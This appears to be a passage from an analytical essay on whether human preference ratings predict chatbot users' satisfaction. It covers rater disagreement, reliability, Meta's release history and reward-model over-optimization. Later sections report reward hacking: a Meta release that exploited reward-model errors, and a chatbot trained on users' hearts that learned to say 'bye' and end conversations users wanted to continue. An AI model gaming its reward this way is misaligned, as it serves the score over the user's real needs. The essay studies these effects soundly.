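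Some drawbacks also grow with repetition. At 240 words a minute, an extra 300 words take 75 seconds to read. That hardly matters to a rater who is paid to read them once, but someone who gets 20 such answers a day loses 25 minutes. Scale AI's users favored replies that loaded more slowly, perhaps because a delay suggests careful thought, but few people would enjoy that delay fifty times a day. Even the direction of this effect is uncertain, because Caoui found that voters liked reasoning models less than their benchmark scores would predict, and attributes this to their slowness.

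Suppose a chatbot's enthusiasm is worth 2 points to a user in the first week and its value halves every week, while the extra reading takes away 0.5 points each week. The net value is 1.5 points in the first week, 0.5 in the second, zero in the third and negative from then on. By the end of the eighth week, the user would have been slightly better off without the enthusiasm. A rater who compared two answers on the first day would still have correctly reported their initial preference. These numbers are invented, and none of the comparison studies above followed the same people for weeks to see how quickly such effects fade.

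Users may also like these features, in which case raters who reward them correctly predict what users will prefer. Li and colleagues regard style as a real part of human preference. They also concede that longer answers may be better in ways their method doesn't measure, so correcting for length can remove some of the quality a ranking should capture. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's chatbot comparison site, describes many style effects as ordinary human tendencies that are hard to separate from genuine preference.

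Caoui goes further and treats style as part of what makes a chatbot valuable. Caoui estimates that more capable models account for 61% of the rise in value to the average user between July 2024 and July 2025, and that changes in tone, readability and formatting account for most of the rest. For practical advice, the share due to style was at least 44%. But these estimates come from votes on single exchanges, so Caoui has to assume that a user's first reaction reflects lasting value.

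There is some evidence that a preference for a model's style can last. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5 because some users still preferred the older model's style. Those users preferred it after long use, but people who miss a product enough to complain may not be typical. A developer could test this by giving randomly chosen users a terser version of the same model for a month, then letting them choose which version to keep.

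## What disagreement among raters says about their predictive value

Raters disagree even when they see the same question on the same screen. Averaging more labels corrects for disagreement caused by carelessness, but when raters disagree about something that also divides users, averaging hides the split, which a developer needs to know about to predict users' choices.

### From noise to information

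In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) found that disagreement among raters measured how clearly a sentence expressed a relation between two medical terms. They asked crowd workers which relation each sentence expressed. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They split over one about using DDT against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics were scarce, which only implies that antibiotics treat the disease. Aroyo and Welty therefore rejected the assumption, held for decades by researchers who built language datasets, that every item has one correct label and that disagreement is a sign of poor work.

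Aroyo and Welty also argue that stricter guidelines can remove disagreement without improving the labels. One earlier project told annotators to treat locations as permanent. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky going somewhere to get away from Washington counted as placing her in Washington. Annotators who followed the rule would agree on a label that many readers would reject.

The researchers still wanted to catch careless workers, so they measured how often each one disagreed with the others. They first set aside the least clear sentences to avoid penalizing workers for honest differences of opinion. In their experiments, the spread of labels settled at about 15 workers per sentence, though they expect this number to vary between tasks.

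A split among 15 people could still be due to chance. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such splits recur with new raters. They asked 50 workers to rate each pair of sentences for how likely the second was to be true if the first was. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they held out 10 ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single peak and one that could have several. If people differed only through random error around one right answer, extra peaks would not help predict the held-out ratings.

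For most pairs, the model with several peaks predicted no better than the model with one. But where the two differed, the one with several peaks nearly always predicted better. When a pair's ratings have several peaks, the average can fall between them, at a value few people chose. This is good evidence that some splits are reproducible, but it doesn't show that both sides are reasonable, since a confusing instruction could also divide raters into two groups.

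In 2022 Barbara Plank named the phenomenon "human label variation" to distinguish disagreement that reflects ambiguity or differing views from mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*) because it represents the diversity of human values. Their argument is about whose views should count, and it would hold even if the variation predicted nothing. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and describe a "consensus trap," in which annotation projects still treat disagreement as technical noise.

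### Four causes of a split

Suppose raters split over the two replies about the missed wedding. Some may have misread a reply or clicked the wrong button. The prompt is also ambiguous, because the user doesn't say whether they want comfort or advice. Raters may also disagree in their values, such as whether work is a good enough reason to miss a wedding, or over what "helpful" means. Aroyo and Welty found differing readings between medical experts and lay workers. The experts tended to mark a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't express it, while the lay workers read the sentences more literally.

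Adding raters will average out disagreement caused by rating errors. If raters disagree because a request is ambiguous, they need more context, ideally from the person who made the request. If they interpret the criterion differently, it needs to be clearer. Disagreement that reflects different values doesn't need fixing, but those values have to be roughly as common among the raters as among the users.

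### How much of the disagreement is error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two public preference datasets for which they could obtain every rater's answer. In MultiPref, four raters judged each pair of responses, and they disagreed about which was better on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response, and they disagreed on 24% of pairs. These counts leave out pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

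The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to look for causes, and some pairs had more than one. Length was the most common, a factor in 38% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32%, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. The researchers concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than rater error.

Xu, Santosh and Plank cite this study as showing that annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disputes. The category they seem to have in mind, at 14% and 24%, covers false statements and other flaws in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, rather than annotation error. The classification has no category for raters who hurried or misclicked, so it can't show how often they did.

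A plausible reason for a split also isn't necessarily its cause. When one response is longer than the other, a researcher can attribute almost any disagreement to length. Suppose all four raters prefer response A, but each picks B by mistake 15% of the time. At least one rater will dissent on about 48% of pairs, which is more than the disagreement in MultiPref. A rater with that error rate would repeat their choice 74.5% of the time, close to the 73.9% measured for raters' clearest preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

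The comparison is rough, because it ignores ties and comes from a different task. Careless mistakes are also a less convincing explanation when several raters strongly prefer each side. But the comparison shows that disagreement between raters is weak evidence of what caused it. Asking the same raters again is more informative, because those with settled tastes will mostly repeat their answers, unlike careless raters.

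### The ceiling that unreliability sets

Random error limits how well any rating can predict an outcome. Write a rating as X = T + e, where T is the part that would recur if raters judged the item again and e is random error. Write the outcome, such as users' satisfaction, as Y = U + f in the same way. The reliability of the rating is the share of its variance that comes from T. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U, they spread out the ratings and outcomes without making them move together. The correlation therefore shrinks:

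observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rating × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between ratings and outcomes is 0.7, one rater's score has a reliability of 0.5, and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation is then 0.7 × √0.4, or about 0.44. Averaging the scores of k raters raises the reliability from r to kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a rating whose true correlation is only 0.2, as might happen if the instructions asked about the wrong quality.

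| Raters per item | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.7 | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Going from one rater to five recovers most of the available predictive value. The remaining gap between 0.63 and 0.7 comes from noise in the outcome, which only better measurement of users can reduce. Adding raters does little to improve prediction when they are rating the wrong quality (last column).

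The limit can be severe. In the film-recommendation study by Müller and colleagues, single scores had reliabilities between 0.12 and 0.30, so they could not correlate with the outcome above about 0.35 to 0.55, even if they measured exactly the right thing and the outcome had no noise. Averaging the scores of about five raters raises the limit to between 0.64 and 0.83.

Because of this ceiling, a weak correlation between ratings and live results doesn't prove that raters judged the wrong thing. The true correlation could be 0.7 when the observed one is 0.44. A developer who knows both reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of their product, here √0.4.

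Whether differences in taste among raters count as error depends on whose opinion is being predicted. A reliability estimate based on agreement treats them all as error. That is reasonable for predicting the average user's opinion, which a larger sample of raters will estimate better, but it is a mistake for predicting a particular user's opinion, because differences in taste are then part of what the developer wants to predict.

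### Labels without preferences

The formula also assumes that a rater has a stable judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false, drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were only weakly related on several issues. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations stand out at the time. They may choose one of two options but give the other a higher score.

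Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a label reflects a real preference. A developer can ask the same question later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or compare a rater's answers to different questions about the same value. If an answer changes over time, Ghafouri and colleagues infer that the rater probably had no real opinion (a "non-attitude"). They take a change with wording as a sign that the rater formed the preference while answering (a "constructed preference"). On a 100-point scale, they treat scores that differ by no more than 15 points as consistent.

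The researchers applied the test over time to the PRISM ratings, which contained 44 cases where one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | What the label reflects | One person's scores for the same reply | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
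| Constructed preference | Whatever was salient at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A misread or confusing task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Real values or tastes, here not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the task that causes measurement artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

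The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the cases, but that share can't be applied to labels in general, because the sample contains only people who gave the same reply contradictory scores. The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers defined a non-attitude as a label on content that gives no plausible basis for a preference, so contradictory scores for greetings fit almost by definition. Some of those scores may have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants scored up to four replies to their opening message together, so the same greeting could reasonably get 100 beside a broken reply and 50 beside a warmer one.

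The paper's broader figures for PRISM are hard to interpret. It reports inconsistent scores in 19.9% of 683 pairs of similar items, but an appendix gives 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent in the smaller set involved identical replies, and a rater who gives different scores to different replies isn't being inconsistent.

### Consistency and harm ratings

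Ghafouri and colleagues used harm ratings for the test of wording. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful). An AI model had written 11 versions of each of several thousand prompts, ranging from benign to clearly dangerous, and the researchers deliberately selected many borderline ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this set and judged three to be equivalent requests worded differently. On those three, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0.

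That person's scores are hard to defend, but the general finding is based on very few prompts, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The two reactor prompts also had different average scores, 79.6 and 64.7, and raters may have seen a real difference, since one version included ignoring alarms. On an equivalent pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters changed their scores by that much.

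The result with the largest practical implications concerns which raters are consistent. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers computed

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

A low inconsistency value means that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points.

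The figures of 18.6% and 13.2 points both look too high. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent ones changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent ones changed 11. The 18.6% figure matches only the sum of these changes, but a developer who filters raters would restrict the pool in just one of these ways. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves of the raters, and dropping one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

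Any change of raters would flip some verdicts on borderline prompts, so a fair comparison would also remove a random half of the raters. Without that comparison, the effect of inconsistency itself remains unknown.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Prompts on one theme can range from mild to dangerous, so a careful rater should score them differently. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt involving children would look more consistent than one who notices which are dangerous.

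The scale's upper limit adds another distortion. Suppose a lenient rater gives three prompts 55, 70 and 85. A strict rater sees the same differences between them but would score each one 40 points higher. Because the scale stops at 100, the strict rater has to give 95, 100 and 100, which vary much less. Dividing by each rater's overall variance only partly corrects this, because the strict rater's low scores for benign prompts keep that variance high. The upper limit may therefore explain some of the link between consistency and strictness.

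The analysis includes no deployment outcome, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Removing inconsistent raters would make harm verdicts stricter. If users resemble the more lenient raters, the filtered labels would predict users' judgments less accurately.

### How much damage empty labels do

Non-attitudes, or answers from raters who have no opinion, may do limited damage even when they are common, as long as they are random. Suppose 30% of raters have no opinion and guess between two responses, and 80% of the rest prefer response A. A then receives 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of the votes. The guesses shrink A's majority but don't reverse it, and a developer can compensate by collecting more labels.

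The danger is greater when raters without an opinion all rely on the same cue. Suppose 70% of raters have an opinion and 60% of those prefer A, but everyone else picks B because it is longer. A then gets 42% of the votes, and adding more raters would only confirm the wrong winner. Users also form preferences on the spot, so these labels may still predict their choices if the same cue is easy to notice in the product.

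Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to the cost of annotation. A rater who labels 2,000 items would see 100 of them twice. Even if non-attitudes turn out to be rare, the repeats would be worth the cost because they would give a developer its own estimate of random error.

### What a majority label or single score discards

Suppose 55% of the people who ask about a missed wedding want comfort and 45% want advice. Those who want comfort would give a reassuring response (A) 7 out of 10 and a frank response (B) 6. Those who want advice would give A a 2 and B a 6.

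By majority label, A wins because 55% prefer it. B has the higher average score, 6 against 4.75, because the advice seekers dislike A so much. A reward model trained on every individual choice would learn a gap of 0.2 in A's favor, the same gap it would learn if all users were nearly indifferent. None of these summaries shows which group prefers which response. A developer who knew could give each group its preferred response and reach an average of 6.55.

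Majority labels also exaggerate agreement. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of five raters will choose it about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters about 98% of the time. The larger panel identifies the more popular option more reliably, but a model trained on its majority labels would learn that almost everyone prefers A.

Zhang and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in a reward model they trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores. The gap it predicted between two responses averaged 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. So the model scored pairs that deeply divided raters more like pairs with a clear winner than like ties.

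An AI judge had a similar problem. It named a winner about as often for MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed (73.8%) as for those on which they agreed (73.1%). Picking a winner in disputed cases can penalize a model for a defensible policy, such as asking what the user means. Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, the researchers found six unclear prompts to which some model had responded by asking for clarification. The response asking for clarification lost in five of the six.

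The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues illustrates the problem with a question that has two defensible answers. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed only in 1963. A reward model trained to prefer a single answer will score the other date lower, although people in some parts of the country may have good reason to give it.

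Their statistics on how picking a winner distorts support are less convincing. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses. The one listed first won 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14, although most participants accepted each of them about equally often. With three raters per prompt, ties are common. If every response had the same 65% chance of acceptance and ties went to the response listed first, the expected wins would be about 56, 31 and 19. The first response's lead may therefore come mostly from how ties were broken.

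### Keeping, modeling or dropping disputed labels

A developer can train a model on the full distribution of labels to forecast how users as a whole will divide. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts both the average score for each response and how much raters' scores will vary. It was no better than an ordinary reward model at predicting individual raters' choices (66.4% accuracy compared with 66.3% on MultiPref), but it was better at detecting disputes. Given one pair of responses that raters strongly disagreed about and one that they agreed on, it identified the disputed pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

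This gain is modest and the models date from 2024, but it comes with no loss of accuracy and helps developers see where a predicted winner will disappoint many people. Training such a model requires several labels per item, and AI models may be a poor substitute for human raters. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how human labels would divide on five datasets. On items where raters were closely split, reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of matched tests. Newer models have since surpassed the DeepSeek-R1 series used as the reasoning models, but training that rewards one correct answer could plausibly have the same effect on them.

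A rater's own past scores predict that person's judgments better than the group's average scores do. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one rater's scores for 100 of the PluriHarms prompts and asked it to predict the same rater's scores for the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points out of 100. With the group's average scores for the 100 prompts instead, the error was 25.4, barely better than the 26.3 with no examples. Part of the improvement could come from learning how a person uses the scale, such as a habit of giving high numbers, rather than what the person values.

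Other evidence also suggests that raters have stable habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to identify which of four annotators had produced a label and its written explanation. It was right 57% of the time from one annotation and 96% of the time from an average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations make this easier because people have recognizable writing styles. The result also comes from only four annotators, so it supports modeling individuals but doesn't show how much doing so would improve predictions about users.

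A model of individual raters doesn't automatically help with users, because a new user has no history. The developer would have to ask for feedback or match the user to a similar rater. Matching on background would probably work poorly, since demographic and psychological traits by themselves explained only 2.3% of the variation in PluriHarms scores. Combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%.

The remaining option is to drop disputed items, as HelpSteer2's original release did for examples with high disagreement. Dropping them makes sense when raters misunderstood the task or a retest shows that their answers were random. Zhang and colleagues also recommend it for tests of general ability, so that an AI judge doesn't penalize a model for taking one reasonable side.

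Dropping disputed items makes a model look more accurate than it will be in deployment, though. Suppose a reward model predicts people's choices correctly on 85% of the pairs that raters agree on and 55% of the disputed ones, and 30% of users' requests are like the disputed pairs. Its accuracy would be 85% on the cleaned data but 76% in deployment (0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 55%). The developer also loses data that could have shown how users divide on such requests.

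## Preference labels compared with live experiments

Companies rarely publish preference labels alongside live results. Google's query-owner study reported one such comparison but withheld the details. Nie and colleagues report live results for 11 of the 15 chat-character versions that Meta built between January 2024 and April 2025. Readers can use these results to check whether each version that annotators favored also increased engagement.

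### What Meta asked its annotators

Meta's annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then ranked two possible replies by how engaging they were. The conversations came either from earlier traffic or from the annotators' own chats with the character, in which they judged its replies turn by turn. Meta's question was unusually close to the outcome it wanted to predict, whereas many other projects ask which reply is more helpful.

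Meta trained two kinds of reward model on these rankings. The pointwise model scores each reply by itself, and Meta used its scores in training. The pairwise model compares two replies and picks the better one, and Meta used it as a second check on each new version. The reward model's win rate is the share of prompts on which it ranks the new version's reply above the previous version's.

The labels went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 correctly predicted 57.5% of annotators' choices in a December batch of existing conversations, and only 51.3% in a December batch of interactive chats, where guessing would give 50%. After Meta added the newer labels to the training data, accuracy rose to 74.2% and 66.9%. More recent prompts also helped. In a live test of two models trained from the same starting point, the one trained on prompts from recent conversations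 had 10.6% higher engagement depth than the one trained on prompts from conversations with older versions of the model.

### Before the launch

Before the public launch in July 2024, annotators also compared each new version directly with the one before it. The new versions won between 50.2% and 52.5% of these comparisons. It would take about 240,000 comparisons to distinguish a 50.2% win rate from a tie. But the small wins are consistent with a second set of results, in which Meta's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the five wins from version 3 to version 7 add up to a score gain of 0.26, while the rise against GPT-4o implies 0.32.

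Meta tested three of these early versions on small groups of users. The margins in the table are for 95% confidence.

| Version | Annotators' win rate | Reward model's win rate | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 53.6% | 0.84% ± 0.74 | 3.2% ± 2.7 |
| 3 | 50.4% | 56.5% | 0.40% ± 0.74 | 2.6% ± 2.5 |
| 4 | 50.2% | 57.4% | 0.62% ± 1.1 | 2.1% ± 3.9 |

All six lifts were positive, but three of their intervals included zero. Depth lifts and annotators' win rates both fell from version 2 to version 4, while the reward model's win rates rose. With only three versions and such wide intervals, that pattern could easily be due to chance. The paper has no other direct comparison of human win rates with live results, because Meta reports no side-by-side human comparisons for the versions it released after the launch.

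### The eight public releases

The only win rates for the later versions come from the reward model. Meta calculated them separately for prompts from public users and prompts from internal testing.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% ± 1.3 | 3.5% ± 4.4 |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | 1.73% ± 1.0 | 1.4% ± 4.5 |
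| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | 2.09% ± 1.2 | 3.8% ± 3.5 |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 4.47% ± 1.0 | 18.2% ± 2.5 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | 0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | 2.12% ± 0.6 | 19.4% ± 2.3 |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | 8.8% ± 2.4 | 11.2% ± 3.9 |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | 0.41% ± 0.5 | 5.0% ± 1.0 |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight releases improved both breadth and depth. Their table supports six, because the estimate for version 8's breadth is slightly negative. Both gains were statistically significant in four releases (10, 11, 13 and 14). This is still a good record for a process built mainly on annotators' preferences, and it suggests that those preferences roughly matched what improved breadth and depth.

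It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the labels, because the live lifts reflect everything that changed between releases. Version 9 introduced image generation, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, nearly the whole lift for that release. Version 10 began sending images without waiting for a request. In a separate test, a change of training method raised breadth by another 1.5%. The live lifts also measure only engagement, not whether the conversations were good for users.

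The reward model's win rates on user traffic ranked seven of the eight releases well. Without the eighth, version 12, the win rates have a rank correlation of 0.93 with breadth lifts and 0.64 with depth lifts. Including it lowers the correlations to 0.45 and 0.10. The exact figures mean little with so few releases, but the drop shows how much one failed prediction can weaken an otherwise useful forecast.

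### Version 12

The reward model preferred version 12 on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, the highest win rate of any release, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. On internal traffic, the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chat model toward replies that the reward model scored unreliably.

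Two ordinary safeguards did not prevent the failure. Meta kept its evaluation conversations separate from its training conversations, but a chat model trained to score highly with a reward model will also score highly on new prompts. A second check, the pairwise reward model, favored version 12 on 66.8% of user prompts, but both reward models were trained on the same annotators' choices, so they could easily share errors.

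Nie and colleagues also mention heavy use of emoji. But in their table, 16.7% of version 12's replies to internal prompts contain emoji, compared with 20.2% for version 10, which did well. Version 12 may have used more emoji per reply, or the problem may have been worse with public users, but exactly what went wrong is unclear.

After this failure, Meta decided to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. If Meta had applied this limit to user traffic from the start, it would have blocked version 12, but also versions 11 and 14, which produced two of the largest gains. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 did so only when the win rate was measured on internal traffic or with the pairwise model.

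Disagreement between the two win rates looks more promising as a warning. The internal win rate was below 50% only for versions 8 and 12, the two releases that failed to improve both measures. But this pattern, like the 65% limit, comes from looking back at eight known results. A fair test would set the rule before new releases go live, as *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* does with its engagement forecasts.

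### How a score outruns quality

Version 12 is probably a case of over-optimization, which can begin even when a reward model's errors are random. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. A developer samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Because the variances of quality and error add up, the standard deviation of the score is √2 times that of quality. In units of the standard deviation of quality, the winner's score is therefore about 2.5 × √2, or 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real:

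expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

When quality and error have equal variances, the winner's expected quality is half its score, or about 1.8. The other half is error, because the response that scores highest among 100 usually has a favorable error as well as good quality.

With errors like these, quality rises half as fast as the score, so the developer gains less than the increase in score but never loses quality by selecting more strongly for high scores. A rare, large error changes this. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 20 to its score but has no effect on its quality.

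| Responses sampled | Score gain, normal error only | Quality gain, normal error only | Score gain, with the phrase | Quality gain, with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14.6 | 1.0 |

There is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 responses contains the phrase. When one does, it wins almost regardless of its quality. So going from 100 responses to 1,000 nearly triples the score gain but cuts the quality gain by more than a third. A developer who watched only the score would think the model was improving quickly.

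### When the real gain vanishes

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso worked out when selection by score stops improving quality at all. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), they write the score as X + V, where V is quality and X is an error independent of it. They then take the average quality of responses that score above a threshold t,

E[V | X + V ≥ t]

and ask what happens as the threshold rises. The answer depends on how common extreme errors are. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than a bell curve would allow, and huge values of quality are rarer, the average falls back to that of a randomly chosen response. An enormous score then almost always comes from an enormous error, so it carries no information about quality. If the error has light tails, as a normal distribution does, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

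In the heavy-tailed case, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does not guarantee safety. A model can reach a very high average score by producing an extreme response very rarely. Because this barely changes its overall behavior, the penalty stays small.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. If errors are independent, a better response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so selection at worst gives the same average quality as choosing a response at random. Selection can leave users worse off than that only if errors favor bad responses, as when flattery raises the score and makes the advice less useful.

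Some errors in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds the same constant to every otherwise correct score. This doesn't change the ranking of responses, so selecting by score still picks the best one.

### Experiments with a stand-in for raters

Measuring over-optimization directly would take a large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. They used it to label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one. As optimization continued, the large model's scores first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

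When the method of optimization was picking the best of n responses, the large model's score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected responses have moved from the model's usual output (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted it to selections from up to 1,000 responses and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. More training data raised the peak and reduced over-optimization. The language models were versions of GPT-3, now long obsolete.

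A newer experiment gives a clearer picture of how much extra labels help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the stand-in rater and collected up to 300,000 comparisons from it. They also proved, for a simplified version of the problem, that the real gain obeys

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

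Here σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit the prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The limit rises slowly as labels are added. If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 38%. In the experiment, the peak gain grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. In one set of tests, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

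In both experiments, the stand-in rater supplied the labels and made the final evaluation. The results therefore measure how far a reward model departs from the rater it learned from, but not how far raters differ from users. A live test like Meta's reflects both differences, so a release could fail even if the reward model had copied the annotators perfectly.

### Ways to limit over-optimization

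One remedy is to collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which this slowed over-optimization, though each round helped less than the last. Meta's version 12 failed even though the company regularly retrained its reward models.

A developer can also prevent high marks for one quality from making up for low marks on another. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, did this for the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Their reward multiplies two numbers:

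reward = B × U

U is a weighted average of scores for usefulness, such as whether the response gives the answer first and whether it repeats itself. B is the geometric mean, or the nth root of the product, of n scores for basic requirements such as factual grounding. If two basic scores are 1 and the third is 0.01, their ordinary average is 0.67, but their geometric mean is about 0.22. A response that invents facts therefore loses most of its reward, however readable it is.

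Rules and AI judges produce these scores, and human experts set the standard for the AI judges. One group of experts sees only the query and the answer, as a user would. A second group also sees the judge's reasoning and sources, which helps them catch errors that look plausible. Senior experts resolve disagreements between the two groups.

In a live experiment, the new system raised RedNote's "valid consumption rate" by 1.03% and cut repeat searches by 2.81%. Fewer repeat searches are a better sign than extra time in an app, because they suggest people found what they were looking for. But the experiment compared whole systems, so it can't show how much the experts' judgments contributed.

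### Users' reactions as a reward

If raters are an imperfect substitute for users, developers could train on users' own reactions. Another team at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose the heart because people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later. They trained a model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart.

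Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, the heart model's average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live experiments. That is much stronger than the link between Meta's annotator-based win rates and engagement. But the comparison favors the heart model, because it was trained on the same behavior it was used to predict, while annotators' choices were used to predict a different behavior.

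Han and colleagues then trained chatbots partly on the predicted hearts and tested them on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Giving predicted hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Since only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, the larger increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

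The second chatbot also learned to say "bye" more often, in 2.8% of its replies compared with 0.7% for the ordinary chatbot. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing the word were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The chatbot sometimes ended conversations that the user wanted to continue. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary chatbot. The user with the angry sister might get warm wishes and a farewell when a question about the quarrel would be more useful.

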